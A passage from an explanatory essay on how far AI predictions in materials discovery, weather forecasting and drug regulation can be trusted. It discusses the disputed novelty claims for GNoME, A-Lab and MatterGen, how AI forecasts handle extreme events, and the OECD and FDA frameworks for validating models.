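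DFT makes this mistake more likely because it models materials at absolute zero, where even a tiny energy advantage makes the ordered structure more stable. In a hot furnace, complete randomness lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position when two elements share the positions half and half (*T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant). At 1,000 °C that is about 0.08 eV, usually far more than the energy saved by ordering two nearly identical elements.

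Giving similar atoms separate positions also makes a crystal less symmetrical, so Cheetham and Seshadri could use symmetry to test the whole database. Its four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry, and they account for about 34 per cent of the entries. Among experimentally measured crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent. I find this more persuasive than the ten random entries, because such a large difference across nearly 400,000 structures can't be due to chance.

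Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the underlying approach was sound, because the overall proportions of elements were believable. They expected DeepMind's list to contain some striking compounds, though they had not found any. In their view, the compounds were only proposals, and DeepMind had not yet discovered any materials.

### A robot laboratory in Berkeley

The second *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported that the team's A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets. The team took the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated structures, and cross-checked them with DeepMind's data. A correction in January 2026 changed the title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and the claimed result to 36 compounds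 out of 57 targets.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a second model chose the temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and moved them to an X-ray machine. If a recipe failed, a planning program used the results to choose another. About 30 per cent of the 353 recipes the laboratory tried produced their target.

To find out what it had made, the A-Lab used *powder diffraction*. X-rays that hit a powder come off strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between layers of atoms. The resulting pattern of peaks is something like a fingerprint. The A-Lab interpreted it in four steps:

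1. The team had no measured patterns for the targets, so it simulated them from the calculated structures.
2. A neural network compared the sample's pattern with those of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. It ran in 100 slightly different versions, and the share of versions that agreed served as a measure of confidence.
3. A second program carried out *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. This also gives an estimate of how much of each compound is in the sample.
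4. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted a success and stopped.

People intervened when the automatic fit was poor. If they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target and counted this as a success too.

Refinement finds the best fit among the models someone has given it. If none of them describes the right compound, the program still returns a best fit, and someone has to notice that the fit is bad.

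### Leeman's re-analysis

Leeman and colleagues, a group of chemists at Princeton and University College London, submitted a critique two months after the paper came out. The A-Lab team had listed 43 compounds in all, including two that needed human help, and classed 36 of them as full successes. (The corrected paper also has 36 successes, but it is a different set.) Leeman's group found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

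| Problem | Compounds affected |
| --- | --- |
| The fit to the X-ray pattern was very poor | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| There was no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

They concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

Take Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help. The prediction had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the spacing of the crystal shrinks steadily as the share of nickel goes up. The spacing is 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample had a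 spacing of 4.203 Å, which implies a nickel share of

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

The team had put in the same ratio, one part nickel to three parts magnesium. The robots had mixed the two oxides correctly, and the result was an ordinary member of a well-studied family of materials.

In other cases X-rays could not have settled the question. Five of the compounds contain lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. When the third metal is tin, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns, because tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons. A perfect match with the ordered version would therefore be equally good evidence for the disordered one.

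The critique was also limited because Leeman's group had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and the group did not present its own fits as definitive. But the group's argument about novelty depends mostly on previously published work, which anyone can look up.

### The correction of 2026

Just over two years after the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. They said that readers had misinterpreted "novel", by which they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar patterns. Reviewers assessed this analysis before the journal published it.

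Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, calls the explanation about novelty a "semantic retort". That seems fair, because the original title included the phrase "novel materials", which most readers would take to mean new to science.

The new analysis deserves more weight. For each of the 36 compounds, the team reports that it could not fit the X-ray pattern satisfactorily without including the target. This conflicts with the critics' view that some samples were just mixtures of other known compounds, but it is compatible with their most common objection, because the corrected paper still counts a disordered version of a target as a success. A reader can accept that the robots made most of what the team asked for and also that most of it was already known.

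The A-Lab never made 17 of its targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. Three others probably failed because the calculations were wrong. For one, DFT put a well-known compound, LaMnO₃, at 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, which made the target look more stable than it was. All the targets were on the hull or within 0.01 eV of it, and within that narrow range the calculated stability did not clearly predict which ones the robots could make.

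### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures by starting with a random arrangement of atoms and removing the disorder step by step, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Users can specify properties such as magnetism or stiffness. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, report that 75 per cent of a sample of its crystals were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, their threshold for stability, but only 3 per cent were below the hull.

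To account for disorder, the Microsoft team compared MatterGen's crystals with about 850,000 ordered structures and 118,000 disordered ones, using a program designed to recognise when a crystal is an ordered version of a disordered compound. By this test, 61 per cent of the crystals were new.

As a demonstration, the team's collaborators made one of them, an oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆). The sample turned out to be disordered. Its bulk modulus, or resistance to being squeezed, was within 20 per cent of the team's target.

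*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this compound was not new. Chemists reported an oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and worked out its structure in 1972. In both that oxide and Microsoft's sample, the two metals share positions at random, and the two structures are the same when one is rotated by 90 degrees. The 1972 structure was in the reference data that MatterGen's novelty check used.

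A defender could reply that nobody had reported this exact two-to-one composition before. Juelsholt accepts that a new composition can matter if it has better properties or comes from an unexplored range. But this range was well known, and the old compound is stiffer, with a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals against 169 for the new one.

The sample may not have had the predicted composition. When Juelsholt fitted the X-ray data again, his fit gave a metal content of 43 per cent tantalum, closer to the 50 per cent in the known compound than to the 33 per cent in the target. He attributes the difference to an error in the original fit, which set the atoms' thermal vibrations to zero. He admits that his own figure could be off, since the paper did not describe the X-ray instrument in detail, but he thinks reviewers should have noticed that zero was an impossible value.

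He could not find earlier reports of most of MatterGen's other published predictions, so one example does not show that all of them were already known. The mistakes in the X-ray fit also seem to have been human. Expert review is not enough if nobody checks whether a known compound would explain the results just as well.

### Why a good screen can pass mostly bad candidates

Even without any trouble over disorder, a search through a very large number of candidates will throw up many false positives. Suppose that 1 per cent of the candidates are truly stable. A screen passes 90 per cent of these, and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates:

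- 100 are stable, and the screen passes 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not stable, and the screen passes 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 candidates that the screen passes, about 15 per cent, are stable. Its developers could still truthfully advertise that it finds 90 per cent of stable crystals and rejects 95 per cent of unstable ones.

The result depends heavily on what share of the starting candidates are stable. If 10 per cent were, the same screen would pass 900 stable candidates and 450 unstable ones, so two-thirds of its list would be stable.

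In practice, the false positives are mostly crystals just above the hull. Matbench Discovery, an early version of the benchmark by Riebesell and colleagues, points out that most candidates lie close to the hull, so even an accurate model often puts them on the wrong side of it. GNoME's final network had an average error of 0.011 eV per atom, so it could easily mistake a crystal 0.005 eV per atom above the hull for a stable one.

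DeepMind dealt with this problem by running DFT on the crystals the network passed. Its figure of more than 80 per cent is already the share of the network's picks that are stable according to DFT. But the same arithmetic applies to the questions of which stable crystals a chemist could make, and which of those would be new. Nobody knows the starting percentages for either question. Cheetham and Seshadri's sample suggests that really new structures are uncommon, in which case even a fairly good automatic test of novelty would let through many old ones.

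### What would have been a sufficient check

The researchers in these projects automated much of the checking as well as the discovery, and the checks shared some of the predictions' weaknesses. The Materials Project stores disordered compounds as ordered ones. GNoME was trained on those structures and proposed more like them, and DFT calculations predicted that they were stable. The A-Lab then compared its samples with patterns simulated from calculated structures that were also ordered. None of these steps was likely to reveal that the compound was a disordered one known since the 1980s.

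According to Leeman and colleagues, a chemist would normally first try to explain the X-ray pattern without any new compound. The pattern might come from leftover ingredients, simpler compounds of the same elements, contamination, or a known disordered crystal. The chemist would claim a new compound only if these explanations fit the pattern clearly worse.

She also measures which elements the sample contains, using a method that does not depend on the X-ray fit. Many chemical societies require this measurement for newly reported compounds. It works properly only if the sample is nearly pure, because otherwise it gives an average over the whole sample. The A-Lab's threshold of 50 per cent was much too low for this. When she cannot distinguish two structures with X-rays, as with tin and antimony, she needs another technique.

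A sufficient check of the A-Lab's results would have meant doing all this for each of the 41 compounds before calling them novel. That was feasible, since Leeman's group checked 43 in about two months with worse data. Nobody could do it for GNoME's whole list. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest building more chemical knowledge into the software, such as the fact that rare-earth elements behave very much alike, so that it filters out the obvious cases. Smit and Garcia (2026) likewise argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that more data will not be enough without chemical insight.

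Unchecked entries can also cause errors in later models, as unmarked AlphaFold predictions in the Protein Data Bank would have done. Berkeley Lab announced in 2023 that DeepMind was adding 380,000 of its predicted crystals to the Materials Project. Juelsholt found a tantalum–chromium oxide in that database labelled as experimentally confirmed, although the real compound has a slightly different structure. Experimental results that nobody has checked carefully therefore need clear labels as much as predictions do.

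Some users need less of this checking than others. A chemist choosing what to try next can treat GNoME's list as a set of suggestions, since a bad one wastes only a few days of lab work. A journal should see the search for known compounds before it publishes a claim that a material is novel. A battery company planning a factory around a new electrolyte needs all five claims to be true, and should have its own chemists make the compound and measure how well it works.

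## AI weather forecasts

Weather services were in an unusually good position to try out AI predictions because anyone can check a forecast within days, whereas a chemist may need months to find out whether a predicted crystal exists. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies the national services of 35 countries, has issued AI forecasts as part of its regular service since February 2025. People plan around these forecasts even though nobody can explain in physical terms how the neural network gets from today's weather to a prediction of rain in Lyon on Friday.

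### How a learned model makes a forecast

Weather models usually start from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. ECMWF makes one by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its previous short-range forecast (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

A physics-based model starts from the analysis. It stores the temperature, wind and humidity at each point of a grid, and a supercomputer uses the laws of physics to calculate how they will change over the next few minutes. Repeating this calculation many times gives a forecast for next week. ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and its best single forecast, HRES, takes about an hour to run. Experts have to improve such a model by working out better equations and approximations, since old weather data do not improve it directly.

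Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, introduced a model from DeepMind that does learn from old data. GraphCast uses a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values: five for the surface, and six quantities such as wind and temperature at each of 37 heights. If X(*t*) stands for all these values at time *t*, the model calculates

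X(*t* + 6 hours) = *f*( X(*t*), X(*t* − 6 hours) ).

Feeding the answer back in 40 times gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

The function *f* is a neural network with 36.7 million adjustable numbers. It passes information between points along both short and long links, so distant weather can affect a place within a few steps. The team set the numbers by training the network on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the ERA5 data. The team gave it no equations of motion, but it got some physics indirectly, because ECMWF had used a physical model to fill the gaps between old observations in ERA5.

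### 1,380 comparisons with HRES

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, which they had kept out of the training data. They scored 69 combinations of variable and height at each of 20 lead times, from 12 hours to 10 days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3 per cent of them. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, which matters less to people on the ground.

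These amount to far fewer than 1,380 independent tests, since a model that predicts temperature well five days ahead will probably also do well at five and a half. The team also left out rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

A more serious worry is that squared error favours blurry forecasts. If a forecast puts a storm 100 km from its true position, it is penalised both where it put the storm and where the storm actually was. A forecast that spreads a weaker storm over both places is penalised less. GraphCast's forecasts, unlike those of HRES, get blurrier at longer lead times. To make the comparison fairer, Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that minimised their error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88 per cent of the targets.

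### Running two systems side by side

ECMWF built a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and ran it as an experiment for some months while national weather services commented on it. The AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, with open access to its forecasts and round-the-clock support. ECMWF (2025) reported that it outperformed physical models by up to 20 per cent on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But the AIFS had a coarser grid than ECMWF's physical model, the IFS, with a spacing of 28 km rather than 9 km, and ECMWF kept the IFS running.

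*Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, reports that earlier versions of the model predicted too much light rain. The developers added a final layer that keeps predicted rainfall from going below zero and sets similar limits on other variables, and the rain forecasts improved. In January 2025 the model forecast a once-in-a-century snowfall on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead. It was still weak at forecasting small-scale extremes, which its developers attributed to training on squared error.

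ECMWF added an *ensemble* version on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts, in this case 51. If 10 of them show a storm hitting Lisbon, the forecaster can put the chance at roughly 20 per cent.

Both systems got a major upgrade on 12 May 2026. The Centre had been running the new physical model in parallel with the old one since February, according to ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026), and gave users the test data so that they could prepare. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some of the new AIFS's scores got worse, most of all in the Arctic, but argues that the upgrade was still right because it added new variables and made the forecasts more physically consistent. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) lists the public pages where the Centre records each system's known problems.

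The Centre has not announced a plan to retire the physical model, and ECMWF (2026) expects the two systems to "continue evolving together". For now the AIFS depends on physical models, because it starts from the same analysis as the IFS and its developers trained it on data that physical models had helped to produce. The two forecasts are therefore not fully independent, and a bad analysis would make both less accurate. An experimental system called AI-DOP forecasts directly from observations, which would remove this dependence.

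In the United States, human forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still issue the warnings, but they use a DeepMind model, WeatherNext Cyclones, whose live predictions have been published since June 2025. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of that centre and the UK Met Office, reports tests of the model on storms from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 and 2024, its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble. Hurricane forecasters normally rely on a weighted average of several models, and adding this one made the average substantially better.

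### Forecasting storms missing from the training data

These scores come mostly from kinds of weather that the training data contained. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the training data. The researchers created this situation by removing the strong storms from that data.

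The team used FourCastNet, an older model that takes fairly little compute to train. Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower central pressure. The team filtered the 1979–2015 training data to remove every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 3 in ERA5. This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version of the data and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

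| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed worldwide | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms removed from one ocean basin | Storms in that basin strengthened, many to Category 5 |

The networks trained without strong storms did worst when a storm was already strong at the start of the forecast. They predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, all their forecasts showed the storm weakening at first. A few forecasts for other storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

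When a devastating storm was coming, these networks produced an ordinary-looking forecast of a moderate one. A user could not have anticipated this error from the usual scores, because the networks were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones.

Networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean forecast that ocean's strong storms much better than networks trained without any strong tropical storms, apparently because they could apply what they had learned from the other ocean. Deep low-pressure systems from the middle latitudes remained in the training data but did not help, probably because they work differently and their winds relate to pressure in another way. For a new event, it is therefore useful to check whether the training data contained anything physically similar and at least as strong, anywhere in the world.

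Dubai's flood of April 2024 fits this explanation. Around the city, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. GraphCast predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. It concluded that the models had learned from those storms, and it found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones.

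The cyclone experiment covered one model and one kind of weather. The researchers expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a current model.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its previous record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. In these cases the physics-based model HRES beat GraphCast and two other AI models at almost all lead times, and the AI models' errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to extrapolate.

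Several groups replied that the comparison was unfair, and their main argument is easy to see with an example. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 °C, and that the record is 40. A model trained on squared error should predict the average, 40. If we then look only at the days that broke the record, this forecast is too low by 1 or 2 degrees, and its error grows with the margin, although no better single forecast was possible. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes hit 42. (Zhang's team knew that picking cases by outcome favours bold forecasts. They ran a second test on cases in which the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES won that too.)

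An ensemble avoids the difficulty by giving a probability, here 40 per cent. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 40 per cent can expect an average score of

0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.24,

while one who always says "no record" gets 0.4 and one who always says "record" gets 0.6. Lower is better, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

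*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physical ensemble forecasts for 2022. Three days ahead, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for heat records 24 per cent better than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to about the same level, but the AI models still had clearly better Brier scores.

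*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles for the same year and found that they forecast heat and cold better at almost every lead time, even when temperatures went far beyond the old records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

Zhang has since worked with some of the critics on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the better model for single forecasts depends on the score. AI models miss more extremes, while HRES raises more false alarms. A city may prefer false alarms to missed extremes in deciding when to open cooling centres, but may not in deciding on an evacuation. Rudner's argument about the seriousness of mistakes therefore applies even to the choice of score.

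The replies answer Zhang's claim about heat better than they answer the cyclone experiment. A record March temperature may be well below what the same place gets in July or what a similar place got last year, so the training data probably contained comparable heat. Nobody has shown that an AI ensemble can forecast an event stronger than anything similar in its training data worldwide.

Cyclone forecasts have since improved. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a DeepMind ensemble predicted storm positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, though its peak winds were still too weak. To correct the winds, WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on measurements from nearly 5,000 real cyclones, and Alet and colleagues report that it predicts intensity better than a specialised American hurricane model.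 Those cyclones included very strong ones, so this result also doesn't show whether AI can forecast storms unlike those in its training data.

### Why early adoption was reasonable

ECMWF starts a new forecast every six hours, about 1,460 a year, and can score each ten-day forecast within ten days. As in CASP, each prediction is made before the outcome is known. If an upgrade makes ordinary forecasts worse, ECMWF will know within weeks.

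Feedback on forecasts comes much more slowly for rare events. *WP-MIP* (2026), a plan for comparing AI and physical models, points out that a year of forecasts contains few of them. Frequent scoring therefore establishes a model's domain of applicability only for common weather.

The physical model helps with the rest, because its equations don't confine it to the range of the historical record. If the AIFS shows a moderate storm and the IFS shows a catastrophic one, a forecaster has a reason to look again. A second AI model would be a poorer fallback, since Zhang's team found that AI models tend to go wrong on the same events, another correlated error that probably comes from shared training data. Keeping the IFS also keeps the decision reversible, which it would not be if a service shut down its physical model to save money.

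Feedback is already a problem for forecasts a few weeks ahead. On 4 December 2026 ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced AI forecasts for up to six weeks. Skill at that range depends on large atmospheric events that happen only a few times a year, so the developers kept the five years from 2007 to 2011 out of training to use for tests. ECMWF still labels these forecasts experimental, which seems right.

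Long-range climate projections can't be checked for decades, and decisions based on them are hard to reverse. A town that builds its flood barrier too low because of a bad projection can't correct the mistake by switching to another model. Researchers are building AI *emulators* that imitate the climate over decades, partly to estimate how often very rare storms will occur. A warmer climate will produce weather outside the emulators' training record. Physical projections can't be checked in advance either, but the laws they use will still hold in a warmer world.

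Sun and colleagues suggest a partial test, comparing an emulator's rare events with those in a physical climate model's simulation of hundreds of years. This would catch an emulator that misses the strongest storms in the simulation, but not errors in the physical model itself, just as checking GNoME's crystals with DFT could not reveal DFT's own mistakes about them.

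## How regulators of chemicals and medicines accept opaque predictions

Medicines and chemicals agencies have long relied on results that nobody can fully explain, and they have written down the conditions for doing so. They do this even though they can't check their decisions as quickly as a weather service, which learns within days whether a forecast was right. A medicines agency may license a drug for decades based on a few trials, and a chemicals agency may never learn whether a substance it cleared has harmed anyone.

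### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium salts calmed patients with mania. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and manufacturers still state on the American label that its mechanism is unknown. The FDA approved the epilepsy drug levetiracetam in 1999, five years before researchers identified the brain protein it binds to. Its makers still describe its precise mechanism as unknown.

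American law allowed both approvals. Since 1962 it has required drug companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not to explain why.

In a Danish trial of lithium from 1970, for example, Poul Baastrup, Mogens Schou and their colleagues took 84 patients already on lithium, kept 45 on it and switched the other 39 to identical dummy tablets. Within five months, 21 patients on dummy tablets had relapsed, and none on lithium had. If lithium made no difference, the chance of all 21 relapses falling in one group would be less than one in a million.

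Randomly allocating patients makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the drug, including in ways nobody has thought of. Researchers can therefore attribute a large difference in relapses to the drug without knowing what it does in the brain. But the trial provides evidence only about patients like those who took part, and only for as long as it lasted. Knowing how the drug works would help doctors guess what happens in other cases, such as when a patient also takes a new drug for another condition.

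The precedent only partly supports accepting opaque AI models. A lithium tablet sold next year will contain the same substance as the one in the trial, but a developer can retrain a model after it is tested, or a hospital can use it on images from a different scanner. Regulators of AI tools therefore have to specify which version they tested and where it may be used.

### Five principles for predicting toxicity

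Regulators of chemicals had to do this for computer models well before the current wave of AI. Tens of thousands of industrial chemicals are in use, and testing all of them on animals would take too long and cost too much. Toxicologists therefore build models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates rules for testing chemicals, agreed that a model for regulatory use should have:

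1. a defined endpoint
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

These are easier to follow with a simple model. In 1981 the toxicologist Könemann studied how 50 industrial pollutants affected guppies and found that this line fitted well:

log(1/LC₅₀) = 0.871 log *K* − 4.87

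Here LC₅₀ is the concentration that kills half the fish, in micromoles per litre, and *K* measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. A chemical with ten times the *K* of another is about 7.4 times as toxic.

The *endpoint* is the effect that the model predicts, measured in a particular way. Könemann's endpoint was the death of guppies, so a regulator can't use his equation to determine whether a chemical causes cancer. An *unambiguous algorithm* gives everybody the same answer for the same chemical. An equation qualifies, and so can a neural network if its developer fixes and discloses the weights. This requirement prevents secrecy, but a network can meet it even if nobody can follow how it works.

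The equation's *domain of applicability* is chemicals that don't react with the fish's tissues. Acrolein, an irritant in smoke, does react, and it is many thousands of times more toxic to fish than the equation predicts. *Goodness-of-fit* is how closely a model matches the data used to build it, and *robustness* is how little the model changes when it is rebuilt without some of those data. *Predictivity* is how well it predicts results for chemicals that weren't in those data, as in a held-out test.

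Könemann's equation also has a *mechanistic interpretation*. Chemicals that dissolve in fat build up in cell membranes and disrupt them, much as an anaesthetic does.

The OECD added "if possible" so that regulators would not reject a useful model because scientists could find no mechanism, or found several that fit. It still wanted developers to look for a link between the chemical properties in the model and the harm, and to record what they found. Requiring a mechanism would have ruled out models for poorly understood kinds of harm, which are often the slowest to test for. It might also have encouraged bad explanations, since an expert can think up a mechanism for almost any correlation.

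But the explanation for Könemann's equation is useful because it helps users understand why acrolein is an exception. Without it, they could only compare a new chemical statistically with the 50 that Könemann studied. A regulator who accepts a model without a known mechanism should therefore want better evidence about where it applies.

Drug regulators let opaque predictions replace some laboratory tests. Under ICH M7, an international guideline from 2014, a manufacturer can use computer models to show that an impurity in a drug is unlikely to damage DNA. The manufacturer must use two models, one based on rules that experts wrote and one that learned statistical patterns from data. If neither predicts that the impurity will damage DNA, the manufacturer doesn't have to test it. The two models should make somewhat different mistakes, though developers build both largely from results of the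 same bacterial test.

### The FDA's framework for AI models

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a more general procedure for AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The procedure covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery. A company may let an AI system invent a molecule by any means, because trials will test the molecule later. This resembles Reichenbach's distinction between how people find an idea and how they justify it.

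A company first states the *question of interest*, meaning the decision that the model will help with. It then defines the *context of use*, which is the model's exact role in that decision and what other evidence will count. Next it rates the *model risk*, which is roughly influence times consequence. *Influence* is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *consequence* is how bad a wrong decision would be. (The FDA rates each from low to high and combines them in a grid, without multiplying any numbers.)

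The FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question of interest | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone decides | The model checks every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of an error | High: a life-threatening reaction away from hospital | High: patients could get the wrong dose |
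| Model risk | High | Medium |

Companies have to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without considering how they use the model. The maker of Drug B can lower its risk by measuring some vials another way, but not by claiming that volume matters less than it does. Rudner argued that the evidence needed for a conclusion depends on how bad a mistake would be. The FDA adds that it also depends on how much other evidence supports the decision.

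In the remaining four steps, the company plans how to test the model, tests it, reports the results, and works out with the FDA whether the model is good enough. For a high-risk model, the FDA may want to know how the developers trained it, what data they used, and who labelled the data and how. The company also has to report the model's performance on independent test data, for example from a different clinical trial, with a margin of uncertainty. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

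If the evidence falls short, the company can test the model more thoroughly, add data or safeguards, or build a different model. It can also rely less on the model by bringing in other evidence. Otherwise it has to narrow the proposed use or give it up.

The FDA acknowledges that people may struggle to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions. It asks companies to describe how they built the model, but doesn't ask for a mechanism, even "if possible". It adapted its guidance on context and risk from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers have reasons besides tests to trust the equations in those models, whereas nearly all the trust in a neural network has to come from tests, so the quality of the tests matters more.

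None of this is binding. The FDA's entry in the government's guidance database still lists the document as a draft, and a notice there warns that the contents lack the force of law. Even a final version would only make recommendations. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. (The FDA (2026) now files its AI guidance under "super intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

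On 14 January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) highlights the advice to match precautions to the risk, follow a model throughout its life and keep to current technical standards. These principles too are voluntary, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says developers "can consider" them. The law still requires a company to show that its drug is safe and effective, whether or not it used AI to gather the evidence.

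### Scoring liver biopsies with AIM-NASH

Both agencies have approved one AI tool, AIM-NASH, for a specific purpose in drug trials. It helps pathologists assess MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. In trials of new treatments, researchers often biopsy each patient's liver before and after treatment. A pathologist grades each biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen cells (0 to 2) and scarring (0 to 4). Researchers use these grades to decide who can join the trial and often to judge whether the drug has worked.

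Pathologists often disagree about the grades. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports one comparison in which pairs of pathologists chose the same inflammation grade only 45 per cent of the time. AIM-NASH gave the same grade 85 per cent of the time when three laboratories scanned the same slides.

The tool's maker, the Boston company PathAI, trained one set of neural networks to label each pixel of a scanned slide as fat, inflammation, scar tissue and so on. They learned from 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second set of networks turns the labelled slide into grades, having learned from the scores of ten specialists. During training these networks treated each score as a sum:

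score from a pathologist = underlying grade + that pathologist's bias

In use, AIM-NASH reports only its estimate of the underlying grade. It can therefore be more consistent than the specialists it learned from, although it uses their categories.

The main test used about 1,500 biopsies from three earlier trials. Panels of experts agreed on reference grades, which the EMA calls the "ground truth". PathAI then compared these with the grades of pathologists working alone and of pathologists using the tool. It measured agreement by *weighted kappa*:

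κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A difference of two grades counts twice as much as a difference of one. PathAI had to show that the kappa for pathologists with the tool was at most 0.1 lower than for those without it.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
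| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

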